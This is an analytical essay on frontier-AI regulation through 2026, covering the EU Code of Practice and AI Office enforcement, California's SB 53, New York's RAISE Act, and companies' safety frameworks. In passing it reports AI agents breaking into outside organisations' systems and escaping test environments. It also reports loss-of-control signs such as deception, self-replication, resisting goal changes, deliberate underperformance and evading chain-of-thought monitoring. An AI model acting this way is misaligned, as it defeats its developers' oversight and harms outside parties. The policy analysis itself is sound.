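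Suppose a company is planning a model well above 10²⁵ operations. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, it must complete a safety framework. It must then identify the model's systemic risks, and the Code names four that every signatory has to consider:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
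3. cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of people.

The company must also look for risks outside the short, fixed list, but the list was controversial. While the experts were drafting the code, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner in charge of technology, insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were also central to what providers had to assess. The final version requires companies to consider these risks but does not include them on the list.

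The company then analyses the risks by collecting evidence from research and past incidents, testing the model, working out how harm could unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. The Code's warning signs for loss of control include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Under the Code, testers should also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. This is sensible but hard to do, because a test that catches one kind of concealment may miss another.

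The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It must divide each of the four named risks into measurable tiers based largely on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. For example, a company might decide that the risk of loss of control is unacceptable once a model can disable its monitoring software in 50% of trials. Its new model succeeds in 30%, and the company adds a margin of 10 points for errors in the test. The adjusted rate of 40% is below the limit, so the model passes. A rival with a limit of 20% would have to add safeguards to the same model or hold it back. The Code requires both companies to justify their limits but doesn't specify which limit is correct.

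If the risk is unacceptable, a signatory must reduce it before continuing, and may need to delay the release or withdraw a model already on sale. This commitment also covers further development and use inside the company.

The company should give a model report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. The company must normally also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators.

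Security applies for the whole life of the model. ASIS International lists multi-factor authentication and limits on shared accounts among the measures to prevent theft or unauthorised release. When something does go wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days the company has after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
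| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report any safety incident, but the European list includes harms far short of that bill's mass-casualty threshold.

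### What signing changes

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. One that refuses must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, for the Commission to assess. Formal European technical standards, once they exist, will carry more weight, because a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offence, but evidence of it would weaken the company's defence in a case under Article 55. The Commission can also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

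Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list.

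Kaplan's complaint has some basis, since the tiers, the safety margin and the deadlines in days are not in Article 55. But someone has to interpret an open-ended duty, and a company that dislikes the Code's interpretation can propose its own. By refusing to sign the Code, Meta mainly gave up predictability, because it can't know in advance whether the Commission will accept its alternative.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

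For the first year the duties applied without any means of enforcing them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four powers, which the AI Office exercises for it:

- **Requests for information.** Under Article 91 it can demand documents that show whether a provider complies.
- **Evaluations.** Under Article 92 it can test a model itself if the documents do not settle the matter.
- **Restrictions.** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
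- **Fines.** It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Just before these powers began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* counts 36 changed articles and six new ones. The best-known changes concern other parts of the law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Article 51 and its threshold did not change, nor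 did the maximum fine for model providers, set in 2024. Accounts of Article 55 written after the amendment describe the duties that legislators passed in 2024. The Omnibus did widen the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of AI systems that run on a model from the same company.

### First requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

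One set of questions covered how developers secure their models, let outsiders evaluate them and monitor them after release. The other covered copyright and training data. Borak puts the total at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone, and says those companies had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks. If Mondaq is right, the figure is a poor guide to how many companies had to answer questions about the safety of their models.

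The requests were headed "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Requests to model providers are made under Article 91 instead, and Mondaq describes them as legally binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in Europe, says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

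In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that their answers arrived on 24 November.

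People familiar with the matter then told Bloomberg that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Neither company had been penalized by then.

OpenAI appears to have breached its reporting duties in one case. The Commission acknowledged that the company had not filed a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with the software platform RubyGems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed the August requests as a first step but warned that they "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

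The AI Office may also have too few staff to do much more. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it has about 125 people for all its work, including part of the supervision of AI systems. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, but its power to evaluate models is much less useful if another government can block its access to them. American export controls delayed its tests of Anthropic's Mythos for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

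### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Critics of the Seoul promises could say that each company assessed itself. The same objection applies to the Code, because a signatory writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. In the example above, two companies followed the Code's procedure and reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

The Commission doesn't have to accept either conclusion. A developer must give its reasons to the AI Office, which can test the model and demand better safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody had the authority to overrule a company. Letting developers set their own limits also leaves room for learning, and a single official limit for loss of control would be hard to defend today because researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk.

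However, the reply depends on an official being willing to tell a company that its limit is too high, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a number the official could cite. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted by Soares, wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a problem. Future technical standards might settle more of these questions. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for standards that industry develops alongside government oversight. If such standards became official European ones, developers would be presumed compliant for meeting a test they had helped to write. For now, the criticism seems to me correct about the first decision on any model, and the AI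 Office has not yet shown publicly that it will decide differently.

### Models that stay inside the company

The second criticism concerns the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a similar exception in the definition of a general-purpose model. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules therefore leave Europeans unprotected during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is uncertain how the Act applies to unreleased models because it is product legislation.

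The Commission rejects this. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier claims that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission's argument is stronger for a model intended for release. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training has finished, and Article 55 expressly covers risks from development. Neither rule would make much sense if every duty began on the day of release. The exclusion for testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such a test as one that uses a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which fits a planned trial better than an escape.

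The Act is harder to apply to a model that the company never intends to sell. A developer might keep its strongest model in California and use it only to design the next one. Under the control argument, this is among the most dangerous uses of AI, yet the exclusion could last as long as the model stays off the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a partial answer based on recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into a product, the model normally counts as placed on the market. Purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others are an exception, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market.

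The Commission could argue that a model which designs a company's next product is essential to that product. The company would answer that a recital can't override an article, and that nobody in Europe has bought or used the model. The guidelines would not settle the dispute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic could give the court its first chance to do so. Those cases would be easier for the Commission than one about a model kept inside the company, because they would concern models that reached outside systems.

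## Late 2025: California and New York pass the first American statutes

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law is more explicit than the EU's about models that never leave the company, requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally. In most other respects it demands less than the vetoed bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, and three months later she and the legislature replaced its text with a close copy of California's. Under both laws, a developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

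### How SB 53 lost its auditor

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode, and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Economic Security California Action had also co-sponsored SB 1047. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show the bill shrinking. One draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and would have sent the attorney general a summary.

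Late amendments removed the audit and, according to the California Legislature's records, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from January 2027, and legislators will have to pass a bill to adopt them. The law Newsom signed is harder to update, although he had complained that SB 1047 might not keep pace with the technology.

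A change of wording also weakened the safety document. The earlier draft required a protocol describing "in specific detail" how the developer tests for catastrophic risk. The final law requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" testing and nine other subjects.

### Whom SB 53 binds

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to make models reason at length. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would cover the model even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold. Computing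 used to answer customers' questions does not count.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use.

The revenue threshold mainly benefits companies with plenty of investors and few customers, since most small businesses couldn't afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations anyway. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out, about the same threshold in New York, that AI developers can attract billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue too. A laboratory that planned to build superintelligence first and sell products later could therefore stay in the lighter tier for years.

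### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
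2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The third item puts loss of control into an American statute by name. SB 1047 had covered it only when the model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 53 covers any case in which the model escapes the control of the people in charge of it, provided that the deaths or damage could be large enough.

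The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The statute also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe immaterial, and the attorney general might disagree.

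### What a large developer must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model may reach them, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

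Frontier developers, large or small, must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product information, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law treats a model as deployed only when the company makes it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a transparency report.

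A large developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. The duty covers only assessments the company makes. Its own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it makes them, so a company that rarely assesses the risk will have little to send.

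Developers may black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

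### Four kinds of incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds:

| Incident | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authority | Death or bodily injury results |
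| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Only the last kind can occur without anyone being harmed. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of its most capable model's weights if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft raised the risk of critical harm, and the European Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Under SB 53, a developer would also not have to report a model that broke out of a test environment without hurting anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer in the process. The definition in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers is slightly wider because it includes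 interference with weights that damages only property, but the act does not explain the difference.

The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries on internal use. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual account that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

### Employees, fines and who pays them

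No inspector visits the developer, so regulators rely heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused.

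Once an employee shows that a warning probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The new chapter covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can report violations of the law under California's older whistleblower statute, but the new chapter does not protect them if they warn of a grave danger that breaks no law.

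Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. One such penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach might bring one penalty or many. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act lets employees who suffer retaliation ask a judge for an injunction, but it provides no injunction against an unsafe release.

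### The bill New York passed in June

New York's legislature had approved a bill closer to SB 1047. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the computing. A model qualified as frontier if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own computing cost more than $5 million. This rule covered distilled models that ordinary compute thresholds can miss.

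Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish it with appropriate redactions, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The tests had to cover whether the model could evade control or help to create another frontier model. Section 1421(2) forbade a developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

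In this version, "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. The ban would therefore have covered a dangerous model that the company used internally, as SB 1047's ban would have. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the deployment, or sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

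### A law signed in order to be rewritten

The bill reached Hochul's desk only in December. She opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with text almost identical to SB 53. City & State reported that the talks seemed to stall at first, with the governor treating her proposal as a best offer and the legislators refusing it. According to WAMC (2025), she agreed to remove the ban on unreasonably risky models, as industry lobbyists wanted.

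In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul publicly objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She had a fair point that rulings on an open term like "unreasonable risk" would be hard to predict. Courts routinely apply the idea of reasonable care in negligence cases, but they usually have accidents and industry practice to guide them, and there is little of either for a catastrophe caused by AI. However, the text she proposed lists the subjects a company must write about and lets the company decide what to say, without specifying a safer limit.

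In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it in the next session. The statute Hochul signed on 19 December therefore still used the old cost thresholds, as Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act*, and still contained the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous frontier models. By its own terms, it took effect after 90 days, on 19 March 2026. The legislature finished passing the amendments on 11 March and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Read literally, the law prohibited deploying such models for eight days, even though everyone involved had already agreed to drop the ban. The amendments postponed the start of the whole law to 1 January 2027.

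### What New York kept

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeals the June version and copies most of SB 53 word for word, including the compute and $500 million revenue thresholds, the framework's ten subjects, and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Legislators won several changes to it.

- **Reporting time.** A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery.
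- **Detail.** The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The sponsors hope this will make it harder to answer with generalities.
- **A specialist office.** A new unit in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, carries out the act and can write regulations.
- **Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs.

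The registration rule is much weaker than a licence. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the state no ground to refuse it on the basis that the company's models are dangerous. A company that operates without a statement owes $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees. The state mainly gains an official list of large developers, a contact at each one, and money to pay its own staff.

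The office's rulemaking power may matter more. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. The rulemaking clause doesn't mention safety measures, so a regulation that ordered developers to make their models safer would likely face a lawsuit.

New York's law has no whistleblower chapter. The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the sums in the June version. But the amendments broadened the law in other ways. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, named evasion of control as a catastrophic risk in itself, and added the summaries on internal use. The office must agree to any unusual schedule for those summaries.

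By September 2026 the office had its first full-time employee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Registration opened in November, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A state spokesperson would not explain how officials would act against a company that failed to do so. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

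Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The centre might supply some of the independent checking that the statute lacks, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models (Engadget, *New York will independently test AI models*, 2026).

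### What fell away between 2024 and 2026

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing; some distilled models | Same as SB 53 |
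| Published safety document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against severe harm | Required by law | Those the company's framework promises | Required by law | Those the company's framework promises |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Yes | **Dropped** | Yes | **Dropped** |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | **Dropped** | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | **Dropped** | No | No |
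| Regular reports on risk from internal use | No | Yes, confidential | No | Yes, confidential |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of stolen weights if nobody is hurt | Yes, if the risk of severe harm rises | **Dropped** | Yes, if the risk of severe harm rises | **Dropped** |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No | No |
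| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Yes | Not in the act | Yes | Not in the act |

Neither final act limits how dangerous a model may be when a company releases it. The closest requirement is that a company's framework explain how it takes its risk assessments into account when deciding whether to deploy a model. City & State described this as a duty to provide a warning. A developer could in principle publish an assessment finding a high risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day without breaking either act, so long as its framework allowed the release.

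### When a company's own promise becomes law

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer that makes a stricter promise runs a greater risk of being fined. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent in more than 5% of trials, while a rival promises only that senior managers will consider the results of such tests. Each then releases a model that gives that help in 12% of trials. The models are equally dangerous, but California could fine only the first developer, because the rival's managers did consider the results.

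The first developer could have avoided the fine by raising its limit to 15% before the release. It would have had to publish the new framework and justify the change, but both acts allow 30 days for this, so the explanation might have appeared after the model was out. A state can therefore punish a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework but cannot require a stricter commitment. New York's office may eventually require more detailed documents, which would make vague commitments easier to spot, but it still could not replace them with strict ones.

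This regulation is unusual because the developer chooses the minimum standard, which in Shavell's account is the regulator's job. This makes some sense, because developers know their models best and can change a framework as quickly as the technology changes. But it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from the framework.

Companies still face several constraints. A company that weakens its framework must do so publicly and give reasons, which journalists, customers and legislators can compare with what its rivals say. Even a vague framework must cover all ten subjects to comply with the act. Existing negligence law also still applies. Lawyers for someone injured by a model could try to use the developer's framework as evidence of what the developer considered careful, though a company that had written little down would again be less exposed.

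Before SB 53, companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made at Seoul and could abandon their frameworks without telling anyone. The law's small fine and duty to explain are real changes by comparison, and they have the most effect on promises that are already precise.

### A first step, or a way to avoid the second?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's legislators claimed less in the act's findings. They argued that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but not consistently enough to protect the public, and that the government needs timely incident reports to notice threats and respond. They also accepted that further legislation might be needed for smaller companies, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

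Supporters can add that SB 1047 was stricter but bound nobody because it never became law. Bores told City & State that New York's negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because closer alignment with California spares companies conflicting rules. That alignment makes the industry less likely to fight the laws, but it also gives companies a reason to resist the next state that wants something stronger.

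The Center for AI Safety, which had supported SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to that bill. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, focuses on the lack of proof of compliance and argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The enacted text largely supports this. A developer must tell the truth about following its framework, but the act gives no outsider the right to inspect the model, the test results or the full document to check. New York's office and research centre reduce the problem without giving anyone that right.

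Whether these laws are a good first step depends on what follows them. Some evidence supports the optimists. Illinois soon passed a similar law with outside audits, and Spangler reports that Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch", which would bring back something like the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Given the wording of the rulemaking clause, she would probably need the legislature to act.

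The incident rules seem to me a more serious weakness than the small fines. A transparency law is supposed to supply the evidence that Newsom had asked for. The most useful evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened comes from near misses, such as stolen weights that nobody has used yet or a model that left its test environment and did no damage. Most near misses fall outside the definition of an incident that both states adopted. A state agency may learn of some through the confidential summaries on internal use, if the developer chooses to include them, and New York's office can pass what it receives to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing this information securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Legislators deciding whether to go further would still depend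 heavily on what the companies chose to record.

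## January to June 2026: how developers answered the first duties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, allowing California to fine a large developer for not publishing a safety framework or for breaking the one it had published. Anthropic released its framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their existing safety policy and wrote a second document for the law.

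### Two documents at each company

Anthropic said that it would use its new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has published since 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Code of Practice. The company still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, for practices that go further than the law requires.

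California can fine a developer only for breaking the framework it adopted under the act. A company with two documents can therefore word the legal one cautiously and make more ambitious promises in the other. Whatever the companies' motives, having two documents has made it unclear which promises the state can enforce, and this affected both main disputes of early 2026.

### Loss of control and internal use

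OpenAI's legal framework combines the European Code's definition of loss of control with SB 53's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. It has three tiers:

1. The model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up.
2. It roughly matches an expert on long, complex work. It can also reliably escape detection by a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.
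3. It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

The third tier comes close to describing superintelligence. But OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except for the risks of AI improving itself, and names no tier at which it would hold a model back. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, but gives no number for those levels. A model in the second tier can also evade many of the tests that would identify it. OpenAI partly accounts for this by treating a test result as the minimum a model can do.

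OpenAI's framework gives little detail on internal use. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where a model might get around its oversight. OpenAI does not explain which cases those are, although SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

Anthropic's framework treats "AI sabotage and loss of control" as a separate category and also sorts models into tiers. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a good outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter. Google DeepMind had extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal use, but the institute could not tell which body inside the company could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. Meta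 had added provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies risks. xAI had set thresholds for dangerous abilities but had no procedure linking a breach to the release decision, which the institute thought made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute also urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

### Scores before and after the law

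The institute's index allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because it graded most of the same companies in December 2025 and again in July 2026. For the July edition, seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Each expert gave every company a grade from A to F in each of six areas, and the institute averaged them. These are the grades for safety frameworks, with the earlier ones from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

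| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two companies' grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. The average gain was a negligible 0.04 points on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. Alibaba's grade went from F to D- even though it has published no framework, so a change of a few tenths may reflect the reviewers' judgement as much as the companies' conduct.

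The panel was not neutral about regulation either, since one of its seven members, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. If that affected the grades, one might expect the panel to find that the law had helped, but it made no such finding. It concluded that the companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. No company got more than a D+ in what the panel calls existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very capable systems.

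### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

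Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

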